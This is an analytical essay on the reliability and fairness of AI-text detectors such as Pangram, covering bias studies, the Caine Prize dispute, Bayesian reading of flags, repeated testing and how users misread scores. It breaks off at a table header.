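In the largest recent study, *Is AI Text Detection Biased?* (Stowe, 2026), researchers at Pindrop, a company that sells deepfake detection, ran 16 publicly available detectors on about 41,700 American student essays. Each essay was labelled with the student's gender, race or ethnicity, economic status and whether they were still learning English. Across the 64 pairs of detector and attribute, the researchers found 12 biases that were both statistically significant and large enough to matter, and these pointed in different directions. Chance alone would produce about three significant results at the usual 5% level, so some of the bias is almost certainly real, but most detectors treated most groups about equally.

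The clearest pattern was that most of the detectors flagged English learners more often than other students. Stowe describes the effect as usually small. However, the analysis controlled for perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, and low perplexity is what got non-native speakers flagged in 2023. If English learners are flagged because their writing is predictable, this control removes part of their disadvantage from the estimate, and the gap students experience could be larger.

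Most detectors also flagged better-off students more often than poor ones. Race and gender mattered little on their own. Among English learners, though, seven detectors disproportionately flagged non-White students, while one disproportionately flagged White students. Some of that difference may come from sample size, since White students are a minority of English learners in American schools and an effect is harder to detect in a small group.

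Stowe found that more accurate detectors tended to be less biased. Part of the reason is arithmetic. If a detector's average false positive rate is r, and a group makes up a share g of the writers, then

the group's false positive rate ≤ r ÷ g

because even if every mistake fell on that group, there would be only so many mistakes to go round. Suppose that the average is Pangram's 1 in 24,000 and that English learners are a tenth of the writers. Their rate can't then exceed 1 in 2,400. A detector that flags 15% of all human text has room for an enormous gap.

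*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested four free detectors on human writing from many groups. Judging by its recall figures, one of them, Desklib, recognised 87% of essays by Black students as human and 86% of those by White students. It recognised 77% of English learners' essays, against 85% for other students. It did much worse on short, informal texts, recognising only 35% of messages in standard American English and 20% of those in African American English. Two of the other three detectors had a similar gap between the two dialects. No school should use detectors like these on anyone. These results can't be assumed to hold for commercial detectors, but they suggest that testing detectors only on essays misses some kinds of unfairness, since students rarely write exam essays in dialect.

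*The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (Pratama, 2025) tested GPTZero, ZeroGPT and DetectGPT on 72 abstracts from journal articles published by 2021. Half were by authors based in five English-speaking countries and half by authors based in countries where most people don't speak English. The study also tested versions that chatbots had generated from the titles and versions that chatbots had polished. Pratama concluded that the tools trade accuracy against bias in ways that disadvantage non-native speakers and some disciplines. With 36 abstracts in each group, one extra flag changes a group's rate by almost three percentage points, so the study can't measure a small gap between the groups.

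The polished versions are still the most useful part of Pratama's design, because non-native speakers have more reason to polish their writing with AI. Journals expect fluent English, professional editing is expensive, and a chatbot is cheap. Karr and colleagues found that Pangram flagged 64% of abstracts that a model had rewritten to improve the prose. So a detector could have the same error rates for every group on untouched text and still flag non-native speakers more often, because more of them ask for help with their English. Where the rules allow that help, an accusation based on that flag would be wrong.

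Pangram's own test covers only untouched text. According to the case study that Bender quotes, Pangram had no false positives on the 25,996 PERSUADE essays in any subgroup by disability, gender, grade, ethnicity, English-learner status or economic disadvantage. Pindrop's researchers drew on the same collection, and most of their detectors flagged English learners more often, so these essays can reveal a bias. The result is good evidence that Pangram has no large bias against American pupils who are learning English. The evidence is weaker for small subgroups, because by the rule of three, finding no false positives in 300 essays is still consistent with a rate of 1%. Bender's doubt about whether Pangram trained on these essays applies here too.

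One study suggests that detectors can use perplexity without being unfair. *Who Wrote This?* describes how Jiang and colleagues built detectors for essays from the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. The detectors, which used perplexity among other features, distinguished human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly and showed no sign of disadvantaging non-native speakers. They were trained on the kind of essays they would be used to classify, whereas Liang and colleagues tested general-purpose tools.

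### The Caine Prize dispute

In October 2026 the argument moved from students to African novelists and journalists. Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, a Zimbabwean writer, won the Caine Prize for African Writing with the short story "The Blue Fighter". The journalist Vauhini Vara then wrote in The Atlantic that the story appeared to be AI-generated. According to The Week's *Can we trust AI detectors?* (2026), Vara reported that Pangram had flagged almost all of it. Vara also relied on a reader's judgment, and allAfrica's *It's My Work, I Stand By It* (2026) quotes the article's description of the story as maudlin and full of tired tropes. Kundizeza denied the accusation and said the story was "entirely my work".

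The Caine Prize opened a review on 11 October and confirmed the award a month later. It interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine that first published the story. An independent forensic investigator analysed the metadata of the drafts, four Word documents representing up to 27 hours of writing and editing. The review found no evidence that generative AI had produced the story and stated that detectors alone are not a reliable basis for determining authorship. This one case cannot show whether Pangram treats African writers differently, because that would require testing many texts by many writers.

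Bender writes that the larger story behind the case is racism. She says that software sold as AI gives racism "a veneer of objectivity", and that Black authors in particular have to meet impossible standards to establish their credibility. She leaves the fuller argument to other writers.

Even an unbiased detector can harm some writers more than others if people use it on them more often. Suppose that suspicious readers scan books by Black authors ten times as often as books by white authors, and that the detector has the same error rates for both, so accusers can truthfully say that it treats everyone alike. Black authors who didn't use AI will still be ten times as likely as their white counterparts to be falsely flagged, and those who did use it will be ten times as likely to be caught.

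There are some signs that scrutiny is uneven. Chakrabarty, who defends Pangram, finds it discomforting that the authors in several publishing scandals were of the same race. *The French Far Right Has Opened Pangram's Box* (De Vignemont, 2026) argues that an anonymous account's accusation against a Haitian-Canadian author in France was part of a political project. But a few famous cases can't show whether people scan some writers' books more often than others', and the argument needs that evidence.

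Other writers complain instead about the software, or at least about what people take to be a machine's style. In *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT. ChatGPT Writes Like Me*, Olang' (2025) admits to sharing some habits with chatbots, such as balanced sentences and a fondness for transitional phrases, and connects them with having had to learn English. A person, not a detector, asked Olang' to rewrite a proposal with "a more human touch". In *AI learned from human writers now human writers are on trial* (The Pan African Review, August 2026), Timi Olagunju makes the related argument that language models got their fluency from people, and that nobody should have to misspell a word to prove that a person wrote something.

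These writers worry that detectors will flag them for polished, formal English, which is almost the reverse of what happened in 2023, when detectors flagged Liang's TOEFL candidates for plain, limited English. Tests on American schoolchildren don't cover these writers.

In a post that Whitcomb summarises, the blogger Cremieux tried to test whether Pangram mistakes careful African English for AI text. If it does, it should also flag articles from before chatbots were common. Pangram flagged none of 150 articles that the Pan African Review published before 2024. The share of flagged articles rose in 2024 and then much more sharply in 2025 and 2026.

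The test rules out the strong version of the complaint, at least for this magazine. A detector as biased as the average one in Liang's study would have flagged about 92 of the 150. The change over time is also evidence against the idea that Pangram reacts to an African style of English, unless that style has changed since 2024.

A smaller bias could still exist. By the rule of three, finding no flags in 150 articles is consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 2%. If the true rate for such articles were 1%, about 240 times Pangram's published average, a test of this size would still produce no flags 22% of the time. Chakrabarty is wrong to argue that a racist detector would flag most or all African books. A detector that wrongly flagged one African book in a hundred and one European book in ten thousand would be badly biased, even though it would pass nearly every African book.

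Pangram's published average doesn't rule out a much higher false positive rate on African magazines. Pangram measured the average on English web pages, and African magazines are a small part of the web. If they made up one page in a thousand, their false positive rate could be 4% without the overall rate exceeding 1 in 24,000.

Another worry is that Pangram may have trained on the old articles and learned that they were human. Pangram's chief executive, Spero, told Cremieux that the company had not trained on the magazine. Outsiders can't check this, and public articles can end up in large web collections without anyone choosing them. VeryFinePrint tested the general worry by scanning 45 old books that had no digital edition. Pangram divided the text into 8,029 segments and labeled four as AI or AI-assisted. All four contained tables that the scanning software, itself an AI program, had invented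 on blank pages. Pangram can therefore recognize human text it hasn't seen before, which makes Cremieux's result more credible.

Cremieux's test is still limited because it covered only one publication. The publication's editors may give the articles a common style, and some contributors may appear several times, so the 150 articles could amount to fewer than 150 independent cases. They also aren't short stories. A better test would use old fiction and journalism from several African countries, preferably including work that was never online.

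### When one writer gets most of the errors

The limit on a group's error rate, r ÷ g, becomes useless as the group shrinks to a few people. Suppose that Pangram never makes a mistake on 9,999 writers out of 10,000 and wrongly flags 42% of everything that the remaining one writes. If they all write equally much, the average false positive rate is

(1 ÷ 10,000) × 42% = 0.0042%

or about 1 in 24,000. The published figure would be accurate, and at a university with 30,000 students about three would find that the detector flagged two in every five of their essays.

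A person can end up in this position without writing very differently from everyone else. If each writer's scores follow a bell curve around that writer's average, and the detector flags any text that scores above a threshold, then the share of a writer's texts that it flags depends on how many standard deviations the average is below the threshold. A standard deviation is the typical amount by which the writer's scores vary.

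| Writer's usual score | Share of the writer's texts flagged |
|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations below the threshold | about 1 in 32,000 |
| 3 below | about 1 in 740 |
| 2 below | about 1 in 44 |
| 1 below | about 1 in 6 |

Real scores don't follow an exact bell curve, but the steep change in error rates is realistic. Writers whose usual scores differ only moderately can have error rates that differ by a factor of thousands. Error rates can differ as much between groups when one group's style is slightly closer to that of language models.

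Repeated flags are therefore much weaker evidence than they appear. A teacher who sees three flagged essays by one student might cube 1 in 24,000 and conclude that the chance of an innocent explanation is 1 in 14 trillion. That calculation assumes the three errors are independent. For the unlucky student in the example, the chance of three false flags on three essays is about 7%.

Liang's results show this kind of clustering in old detectors. If the seven detectors had made their mistakes independently, all of them would have wrongly flagged the same essay in at most about three of the 91 TOEFL essays. They did so in 18, because the same essays were hard for all of them. So checking a flag with a second detector of the same type adds less than it seems to.

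It isn't clear how many writers the current version of Pangram habitually misjudges. Even a large test can't show this if it has only one text per writer, because the results would be the same whether everyone had a tiny error rate or a few people had a large one. VeryFinePrint's 8,029 segments come from only 45 books. If errors are concentrated in certain writers, its clean result is compatible with Pangram habitually misjudging up to about 7% of writers, though nothing suggests the share is close to that. Whitcomb ran 80,000 words of his own through Pangram, including two unpublished novels from before ChatGPT, and got no flags. He points out that perhaps only some people have a style that Pangram mistakes for AI.

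Detection errors may fall more heavily on the essayist Freddie deBoer than on some other writers. DeBoer (2026) reports in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* that Pangram flagged a 300-word section of an essay that he says he wrote without AI, but cleared the full 5,000-word essay containing it.

To find out how many writers are repeatedly flagged by mistake, someone would have to scan perhaps twenty texts by each of several thousand people, all written before ChatGPT, and count the people with more than one flag. Individuals can run a small version of this test on their own old work. Several flags on essays from 2019 would be strong evidence that the detector is unreliable for that writer. A clean result would be less informative, because published work may be in the detector's training data and people's style changes over the years.

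## What does a flag show about a single text?

False positive and false negative rates describe how a detector performs on texts of known origin. To judge how likely a flagged essay is to be AI-generated, a teacher also needs the base rate, which is the share of AI-generated texts among all those the teacher tests. At the base rates now common in classrooms, a flag from one of the best detectors almost always means that a language model produced the wording. A flag from a weaker detector is often wrong if few of the texts are AI-generated, and any detector will eventually flag an honest writer if people test enough of that writer's work.

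### From error rates to odds

A detector's likelihood ratio is how many times more often it flags AI text than human text. To get it, divide the share of AI text that the detector catches by its false positive rate. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that a flagged text is AI-generated:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

Suppose a detector catches 99% of AI text and wrongly flags 0.01% of human text. Outside tests have found rates close to these for Pangram on AI text from ordinary prompts. The detector's likelihood ratio is 99 ÷ 0.01 = 9,900, meaning it is 9,900 times as likely to flag an AI text as a human one. If 10% of the essays it checks are AI-generated, the odds that a given essay is AI-generated are 1 to 9 before a flag. After a flag they are 9,900 to 9, or 1,100 to 1, which is a probability of 99.9%. A weaker detector that catches 90% of AI text and wrongly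 flags 1% of human text has a ratio of 90, so its flag would give the same essay odds of 10 to 1, or a probability of 91%.

| AI texts among those tested | Chance that a flag is right (ratio 9,900) | Chance that a flag is right (ratio 90) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.99% | 99% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 91% |
| 1% | 99% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 8% |

Suppose 100 of 10,000 texts are AI-generated. The weaker detector catches 90 of them, but it also flags 99 of the 9,900 human texts, or 1%. Only 90 of its 189 flags, or 48%, are therefore correct.

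Concluding that a flagged writer is 99% likely to have used AI because a detector wrongly flags only 1% of human texts is what lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. It ignores how many of the texts being checked are AI-generated. In *Who Wrote This?*, the mathematical scientist Santiago Schnell considers a detector that is right about 95% of AI texts and 95% of human ones. About 16% of its flags are correct if 1% of the essays are AI-generated, and 95% are correct if half of them are.

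Forensic scientists deal with the problem by reporting the likelihood ratio and leaving the judge or jury to combine it with the odds they had reached from everything else in the case, as *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) explains. A detector company can similarly publish its error rates, but it can't know how common AI text is in a particular class.

### Finding the base rate

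The base rate can change quickly. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, Reagle ran Pangram on a sample of student responses written for one course since 2019. It flagged none of the 278 from before ChatGPT. Of about 50 responses per term after that, it flagged 6% in 2023, 42% in autumn 2025 and 6% again in spring 2026. If those shares are roughly correct, a flag from the weaker detector in the table would be right 85% of the time when the share was 6% and 98% of the time when it was 42%. A flag from the stronger detector would be right more than 99.8% of the time in every term. A teacher with a very good detector therefore doesn't need to know the base rate precisely.

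The base rate matters much more for texts that are unlikely to be AI-generated. It is essentially zero for an essay from 2019, so a flag on that essay is evidence that the detector makes mistakes. An accuser should also consider what else is known about the writer and the text. If honest writers are 100 times as likely as dishonest ones to have a convincing set of drafts, producing them divides the odds that the text is AI-generated by 100. Odds of 1,100 to 1 would fall to 11 to 1, which still favour AI, but the weaker detector's odds of 10 to 1 would fall to 1 to 10.

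### One detector, several likelihood ratios

A detector's ratio depends on where it sets its threshold. *SnapJudge* (2026), a paper on detecting AI text in mathematical writing, reports how often one of its detectors catches prose by frontier models at several false positive rates.

| False positive rate | AI text caught | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95.7% | 957 |
| 0.01% | 91.9% | 9,190 |
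| 0.001% | 85.8% | 85,800 |

Making the threshold 100 times stricter lowers this detector's catch rate by about ten percentage points and makes each flag about 90 times as strong. That tradeoff is worthwhile for anyone who intends to accuse people. The strictest rate is hard to check, though, because by the rule of three a tester would need about 300,000 human texts with no flags.

The largest outside check of Pangram 4 is consistent with a false positive rate anywhere from about 0.001% to 0.036%. With a 99% catch rate, the ratio of the catch rate to the false positive rate could then be anywhere from 2,750 to 99,000. In a class where 10% of the essays are AI-generated, a flag is right more than 99.6% of the time at either end of that range. If only one text in a thousand is AI-generated, the chance that a flag is right could be as low as 73% or as high as 99%.

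The ratio also depends on which verdict the detector gives. Isley and colleagues report Pangram's results on admissions essays from 2020 to 2022, almost all written before ChatGPT. Pangram labeled at most 0.1% of each year's essays "AI". Counting "mixed" verdicts too raises the share to between 1.4% and 2.8%. If a detector catches 97% of AI text, the ratio is almost a thousand at the first rate and 35 to 70 at the second. Visokay and colleagues also counted "mixed" verdicts, and Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of their 20,100 old web pages. The newer version may make fewer of these errors, or web pages may be easier to classify than personal essays. Until someone tests Pangram 4 on essays, a school should treat a "mixed" verdict as much weaker evidence than an "AI" verdict.

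### What a clean result shows

Bayes' rule works the same way when a detector classifies a text as human. The ratio is now the share of AI texts that the detector misses divided by the share of human texts that it clears. For the stronger detector this is about 0.01, so a clean result divides the odds that the text is AI-generated by about 100. For the weaker one it divides them by about 10. If half of all essays are AI-generated, then 1% of the essays that the stronger detector clears are AI-generated, compared with 9% of those that the weaker one clears.

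These figures hold for students who paste in a plain request and submit the answer. The miss rate is different for people who take more trouble. When Epoch AI had models imitate particular scientific authors, Pangram missed 25% of the passages. With that miss rate and a base rate of 50%, a cleared text would have a 20% chance of being AI-generated. If everyone who used AI ran the text through the humanizer that defeated Pangram 3.2 about 96% of the time, that chance would be 49%, and a clean result would be practically useless as evidence. People who try to evade detection are also the most likely to cite a clean report when accused.

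### Adding a second detector

If two detectors make their mistakes independently, a reader can multiply their ratios. Flags from two detectors that each have a ratio of 90 would then have a combined ratio of 8,100, which would raise the 48% in the table to 99%.

Visokay and colleagues tested the assumption that detectors make independent errors. They ran Pangram's open model, which learned from labelled examples, and Binoculars, which relies on perplexity, on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022. Both detectors wrongly flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. Pangram 4 and the open model come from the same company, and their errors are much less independent. On one set of AI texts, Pangram 4 missed 36% of those the open model had missed and 4% of those the open model had caught. The researchers left Pangram 4 out of their estimate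 because using both Pangram models would have counted some of the same evidence twice.

A second detector is therefore most useful when it works differently from the first. This makes some cases hard to judge, such as one in NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026). A prospective client told the ghostwriter Sally McGraw that multiple detectors had flagged a writing sample, but she says no AI was involved. Flags from several good detectors of different types would be strong evidence against her. But if the detectors were free ones that all react to polished, predictable prose, their flags together might be little more evidence than one flag from a bad detector.

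### Testing the same person again and again

Arvind Narayanan took Pangram's claim of one false positive in 10,000 at face value and asked what would happen if every instructor scanned everything. As Requarth relates, Narayanan estimated that a student submits 500 to 1,000 pieces of writing over four years. The chance of at least one false flag in n pieces, at a false positive rate of p, is

1 − (1 − p)^n

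which gives 4.9% for 500 pieces and 9.5% for 1,000. So 5% to 10% of students who never used AI would receive a false flag before they graduated. At the company's newer figure of one in 24,000 it would be 2% to 4%. At the 0.51% that Emi quotes for Turnitin, more than 90% of students would have had at least one.

The figure of 1,000 pieces per student is high. Thirty courses with five essays each make 150. At a false positive rate of one in 10,000, that lowers the chance of at least one false flag to 1.5%. To reach 1,000, a university would have to scan many short answers, which Emi advises against.

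The formula also assumes that errors are independent rather than concentrated in a few writers. A university that checks 1,000 pieces from each of 30,000 honest students should expect about 3,000 false flags. With independent errors, about 2,860 students get at least one, and nearly all of those get exactly one. If the same errors all fell on 150 students whose style tends to trigger false flags, far fewer students would face an accusation, but each would get about 20 flags and look like a habitual cheat.

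The admissions essays allow a direct check, because every applicant wrote five. The table combines Pangram's "AI" and "mixed" verdicts, since "AI" verdicts alone were too rare to show a pattern.

| Application year | Essays flagged | Applicants with a flag if errors were independent | Applicants with a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.4% | 6.8% | 6.3% |
| 2021 | 1.6% | 7.7% | 7.2% |
| 2022 | 2.8% | 13.2% | 11.9% |

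If all the errors had come from a few applicants whose every essay was flagged, only 1.4% of the 2020 applicants would have had a flag. The actual share was close to what independent errors would produce. This is evidence against the worry that a small group of writers gets most of the errors, at least for this kind of essay, though a few writers could still be flagged repeatedly. The result doesn't carry over to every detector, since Visokay and colleagues found that false positives from Pangram's open model cluster within websites, perhaps because a site's template affects the model's output.

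### Searching an archive

Repeated testing is more misleading when someone does it on purpose. Suppose a critic scans 1,000 pieces by a writer, using a detector that falsely flags one human-written text in 10,000, and finds a flag. The chance of finding at least one was 9.5% if the writer never used AI and about 99% if the writer used it for a single piece, so the finding is only about ten times as likely if the writer used AI. If the critic had chosen one text in advance, a flag on it would be 9,900 times as likely if AI wrote the text as if the writer did. A critic who posts a screenshot of the flagged piece and omits the other 999 makes the weaker evidence look as strong as a flag on a text chosen in advance.

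deBoer ran into a version of this problem. An accuser had picked the flagged 300-word section out of a year-old post. DeBoer has published about 1,200 posts since ChatGPT came out, which by his estimate contain some 18,000 paragraphs. At one error in 10,000, a search through all those paragraphs would have an 83% chance of turning up at least one false flag, so finding one would be almost no evidence that he had ever used AI. Nobody knows how many passages the accuser tried. If the accuser tried only that one, because it read like a chatbot, the flag is much stronger evidence.

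An archive search can be good evidence if the searcher reports all the results. In February 2026 Pangram's chief executive, Spero, scanned 871 articles that one Guardian journalist had published over six years and reported that Pangram classified nine from a single fortnight as fully AI-generated. At one error in 10,000, the whole archive should contain about 0.09 false flags, so bad luck can't explain nine. Pangram is also unlikely to be mistaking the journalist's usual style for AI, because it should then have flagged articles from earlier years. Requarth objects, with some reason, to a chief executive posting this about a named person as a taunt, but it is much better evidence than a single screenshot. The flags could still be explained by the journalist starting to have a chatbot rewrite drafts, or by a change in how the newspaper edits.

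### Why totals tolerate more error

A researcher who wants to know how much AI text a collection contains doesn't need to be right about any particular text. If the error rates are known, the researcher can subtract their effect:

true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (catch rate − false positive rate)

Pangram's open model wrongly flagged about 8% of old web pages and caught about 72% of AI-generated English text in the tests that Visokay and colleagues relied on. If it flags 25% of a collection, the formula puts the true share of AI-generated pages at about 26%, which is a useful estimate. Yet about a quarter of the flagged pages are human, and nobody can tell from the flags which ones. A likelihood ratio of only 9 is far too weak a basis for accusing anyone.

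The correction works only if the error rates come from similar texts. The open model's false positive rate was 4.5% on old English pages but 28.5% on bilingual pages. Visokay and colleagues therefore estimated the rates separately for different languages, text lengths and types of site. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* takes a simpler precaution and calls a book's AI use substantial only if Pangram flags more than 25% of its windows. A 90,000-word novel has about 300 windows, so at an error rate of one in 10,000, a human-written novel has a 3% chance of containing any false positives. It would need 76 to pass the 25% threshold, which won't happen by chance.

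The study of American newspapers shows how an overall estimate can stay roughly right even when some individual labels are wrong. It estimated that about 9% of articles contained AI text, and its database labelled three Wall Street Journal op-eds as AI-generated or mixed. According to Requarth, the Journal's James Taranto put all three through Pangram's website, and none of the results matched the database. One "mixed" op-ed was now 100% human, the other was 100% AI, and the "AI" one was 44% AI. A newer version of the detector may explain this, and some of the new labels may be better. Changes in both directions partly cancel out across 186,000 articles, but each one can affect whether a writer is accused of using AI.

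### How good can a detector get?

Some researchers argue that AI detection is impossible in principle. The argument starts from an imaginary ideal detector that knows exactly how likely every possible text is to come from a person and from an AI. Even this detector has to guess when a text could have come from either. Schnell gives the standard formula for its average error when human and AI texts are equally common:

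smallest possible error = ½ × (1 − TV)

The total variation distance, TV, measures how far apart the two sources are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sources' probabilities of producing each possible text. If people and the AI are equally likely to produce every text, TV is 0 and the ideal detector is no better than a coin toss. TV is 1 only if no text could come from both. Sadasivan and colleagues proved a related limit in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) and estimated that the distance was shrinking as models improved. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) concludes that detection will last only until models come close enough to human writing.

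Detectors work better on longer texts. Suppose a feature appears in 60% of AI sentences and 40% of human ones, independently from one sentence to the next. With one sentence, the best possible detector is wrong 40% of the time. With 25 sentences it is wrong about 15% of the time, and with 100 about 2%. Chakraborty and colleagues proved in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that enough text makes detection possible whenever the sources differ at all, but more text doesn't help if they don't differ. Schnell adds that more text never makes the ideal detector worse, though its error may not fall to zero if the later sentences contain no new evidence.

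A working detector gives a minimum for how far apart human and AI texts are now, because the total variation distance between them can't be smaller than the detector's catch rate minus its false positive rate. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Pangram 4.1 caught about 97% of AI texts with no false positives, so the distance for those texts is about 0.97 or more. The ideal detector would be wrong on at most about 1.5% of them. Several companies' models also have recognisable styles of their own. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

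The predicted convergence has therefore not happened so far for text from ordinary prompts. One likely reason is that companies train chatbots to be clear, agreeable and helpful, and a chatbot that wrote like a random person on the internet would be a worse product. The prediction could still come true, and Requarth notes that people are also picking up habits from chatbots, which would make human writing more like chatbot writing.

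Editing also shrinks it. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) calculates how much of a text someone would have to replace to make it statistically identical to some human source. If no word is more than three times as likely from the machine as from that source, replacing two thirds of the words can be enough. If some words are 20 times as likely, it takes 95%. Fooling a real detector takes less, as the humanizers show. Determined cheats can therefore still fool a detector, but the theorem gives no reason to doubt a flag on text that nobody has tried to disguise.

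Perfect detection is impossible, but that has little bearing on whether to believe a particular flag, since even a detector that wrongly flags only one in 24,000 human texts is imperfect.

### From a flag to a broken rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a text is AI-generated, as the testers defined "AI-generated" when they measured the error rates. An accusation usually needs more than that. "The detector flagged this essay", "AI wrote this essay" and "this student broke the rules" are separate claims, and people often go from the first to the third without noticing the second.

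Even "AI wrote this essay" is vague. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) argues that loose definitions of AI-generated text have made tests of detectors inconsistent. In one benchmark used in *Frontier models need only one text*, researchers label prose as AI even after the lightest AI edit, which changes about 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only when a model has changed more of it than that, so the same text would count as AI under the first definition but not under Pangram's.

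Whether a correct flag means that the writer broke a rule depends on the rule. Suppose a course lets students polish their own drafts with a chatbot but forbids them to generate essays. If 99.9% of a detector's flags are correct but a quarter of the flagged essays are polished drafts, the chance that a flagged student broke the rule is about 75%. The admissions programme that Isley and colleagues studied had a simpler rule. From 2023, applicants had to sign a statement that they hadn't used generative AI, so an applicant who submitted an essay written by a model had almost certainly broken the rule.

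Sometimes no detector could show whether a writer did the thinking behind a text, because different ways of working can produce the same words. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* imagines two researchers who each end up with identical text from a chatbot. One accepted the chatbot's argument without checking it. The other developed the same argument through long discussion with the chatbot, testing every step, and then had it write up the result. A teacher who cares about the thinking would want to treat them differently, but the identical texts give no grounds for doing so.

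Language models can now judge, to some extent, whether a text's ideas came from AI. Among the texts with AI prose in *Frontier models need only one text*, Claude Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas to AI in 89% of cases where a model had supplied them and in 0.7% of cases where a person had. The likelihood ratio is about 127, though it rests on a small sample and perhaps a single false positive. That is strong enough evidence to justify a conversation with the student, but too weak to decide the case when most students do their own thinking. If 5% of the students who submit AI prose had also taken their ideas from the model, about one in eight of those flagged for AI ideas would have supplied their own.

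## Do users trust the verdicts too much?

Over-trust means giving a verdict more weight than the detector's error rates justify. Some users clearly do this, especially with short passages, partly AI-written texts and one-word labels on social media posts. Nobody has measured how common it is. Experiments show that people sometimes fail to correct a machine's mistakes, but apparently none used a commercial AI-text detector. Other people make the opposite mistake and dismiss today's detectors because the 2023 ones were bad.

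### Reading the percentage

A "100% AI" result from Pangram means that the tool flagged every window of the text. DeBoer, who tried to break the tool after a reader accused him of using AI, noticed that many people take the result to mean that Pangram is 100% sure.

The mistake of feeling certain about a flag does little harm with a long essay from an ordinary class, where a flag from one of the best detectors is almost always right. It matters more where AI text is rare. If one text in a thousand is AI-generated, a reader who feels certain about every flag will be wrong about one flagged writer in eleven.

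With low scores, the same misreading makes people too lenient. Suppose a detector flags three separate windows of a ten-window essay and so scores it 30%. This is strong evidence that a model wrote part of the essay, but a teacher who reads the score as a 30% chance of AI use may well take no action.

Some of Pangram's percentages really are probabilities, which adds to the confusion. The Amherst Student's *Letter to the Editor* counts the opinion pieces in that college newspaper that Pangram gave more than a 10% likelihood of containing AI text. There were three out of 997 before ChatGPT and there have been 93 since, about a quarter of the pieces published in that time. A 10% likelihood is quite different from "10% AI" on a results page.

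A total can mislead even someone who understands the score. *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (Albergotti, 2026) covered a month of guest columns in the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and the New York Times. Pangram labelled 10 of the 310 columns at least 80% AI and another 40 partly AI-generated. A reader could conclude that either 3% or 16% of the columns were "AI", depending on whether they count the partly AI-generated ones.

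Percentages from different detectors are even harder to compare, because each product divides up the text and sets its threshold in its own way. After Pangram estimated that AI wrote more than 60% of one newspaper column, Vauhini Vara of The Atlantic ran the column through four other tools. Two flagged 30%, one found no AI, and one suspected AI without giving a figure. In a forum post by silence7 sharing Vara's article, *How AI Is Creeping Into The New York Times*, one reader took the 30% at face value and found it "almost scarier" than a higher figure. Another decided that a spread from 0% to 60% made all the tools useless. Neither reaction is quite right, since scores of 30% and 60% don't necessarily conflict, although the tool that found no AI did disagree with the others.

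### DeBoer's contradictory results

DeBoer ran his tests on Pangram 3.3 in July 2026. The accusation concerned a section about the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates in an essay from a year earlier.

| Text | Pangram's result |
|---|---|
| The whole essay, about 5,000 words | 100% human, high confidence |
| The section on Coates, about 300 words | 100% AI, high confidence |
| Pieces of that section | 100% human |
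| 239 words by deBoer from 2017, followed by 71 words from ChatGPT | 100% AI, high confidence |
| 100 words that deBoer wrote in order to get a flag | 100% AI, high confidence |

The mixed passage is the easiest to explain. ChatGPT wrote 23% of its 310 words, so deBoer expected a score of about 23%. But a 310-word passage fits into one window, so its AI score can only be 0% or 100%. A score of 25% requires at least four windows, or about 1,200 words. One of Pangram's founders confirmed this in the comments under the post. Version 3.3 judged segments of roughly 150 to 350 words, and if a model had written 50 words of a 200-word segment, the program could call the whole segment AI. DeBoer also says that he never got a mixed result in dozens of trials, as one would expect if most of his passages were short.

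So the program worked as designed, but its result was still misleading. A person wrote three quarters of that passage, and most readers would take "100% AI" to mean that AI wrote all of it. Pangram 4, which came out the same month, works at a finer scale and should do better with such passages, although the surrounding text still affects its labels.

The essay and its section are a harder case. A 5,000-word essay has about 17 windows, so a single flagged window would have given a score of about 6%. Pangram gave 0%, so it flagged none of them, including those that contained the section on Coates. This is probably because the windows did not begin and end where the section does, so each mixed part of the section with the text before or after it, which brought the probability below the threshold. DeBoer produced the same effect deliberately. AI text that he buried in human text passed as human,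 and human text that he buried in AI text was flagged.

This explains how two scans of the same 300 words can give different answers, but not why Pangram reported high confidence both times. If a few neighbouring sentences can change the verdict, the detector ought to be unsure. DeBoer is right to count this against the tool, and it is also a reason not to settle arguments by citing "high confidence".

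The scan of the whole essay covered more text, which is a good reason to trust it on whether AI wrote the essay. It is less reliable on whether AI wrote the section, because deBoer himself showed that a long human text can hide a short AI one. His accuser claimed only that AI wrote the section, so neither scan settles the matter.

DeBoer worries that people will start cutting up essays that have passed, looking for a piece that fails. A 5,000-word essay contains about 4,700 different 300-word stretches. These overlap heavily, so they give far fewer than 4,700 independent chances of an error, but they still give many more chances than one scan does.

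DeBoer took about fifteen minutes to write 100 words that were meant to be flagged as AI-generated. They argue, in stiff and abstract prose, that free school lunches lead to communism. Pangram's founder replied that people can fool any classifier on purpose, for example by carrying a gun-shaped object through an airport scanner. DeBoer had already rejected a similar defence in his post. He argued that some people naturally write the way he wrote on purpose, so the tool is like a bridge that fails under a load that some trucks carry every day.

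DeBoer is right that Pangram responds to features of prose that a person can produce, but his experiment can't show how often people produce them by accident. The very low false positive rates in outside tests suggest that this is rare, except perhaps among the few writers who naturally write this way.

DeBoer also thinks Pangram shouldn't accept 50-word texts if they are too short for a confident result. The founder agreed that a "100% AI" result means much more for a 5,000-word essay than for one paragraph, and said the company was still working out how to convey this, so people who received such a result in July had to know this already.

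### Taranto's three op-eds

The labels from the University of Maryland's study of American newspapers are in a searchable database. Requarth reports that James Taranto of the Wall Street Journal re-scanned three of his newspaper's op-eds, got results that didn't match the database, and also asked the writers how they worked.

| Label in the database | Result on the website | The writer's account |
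|---|---|---|
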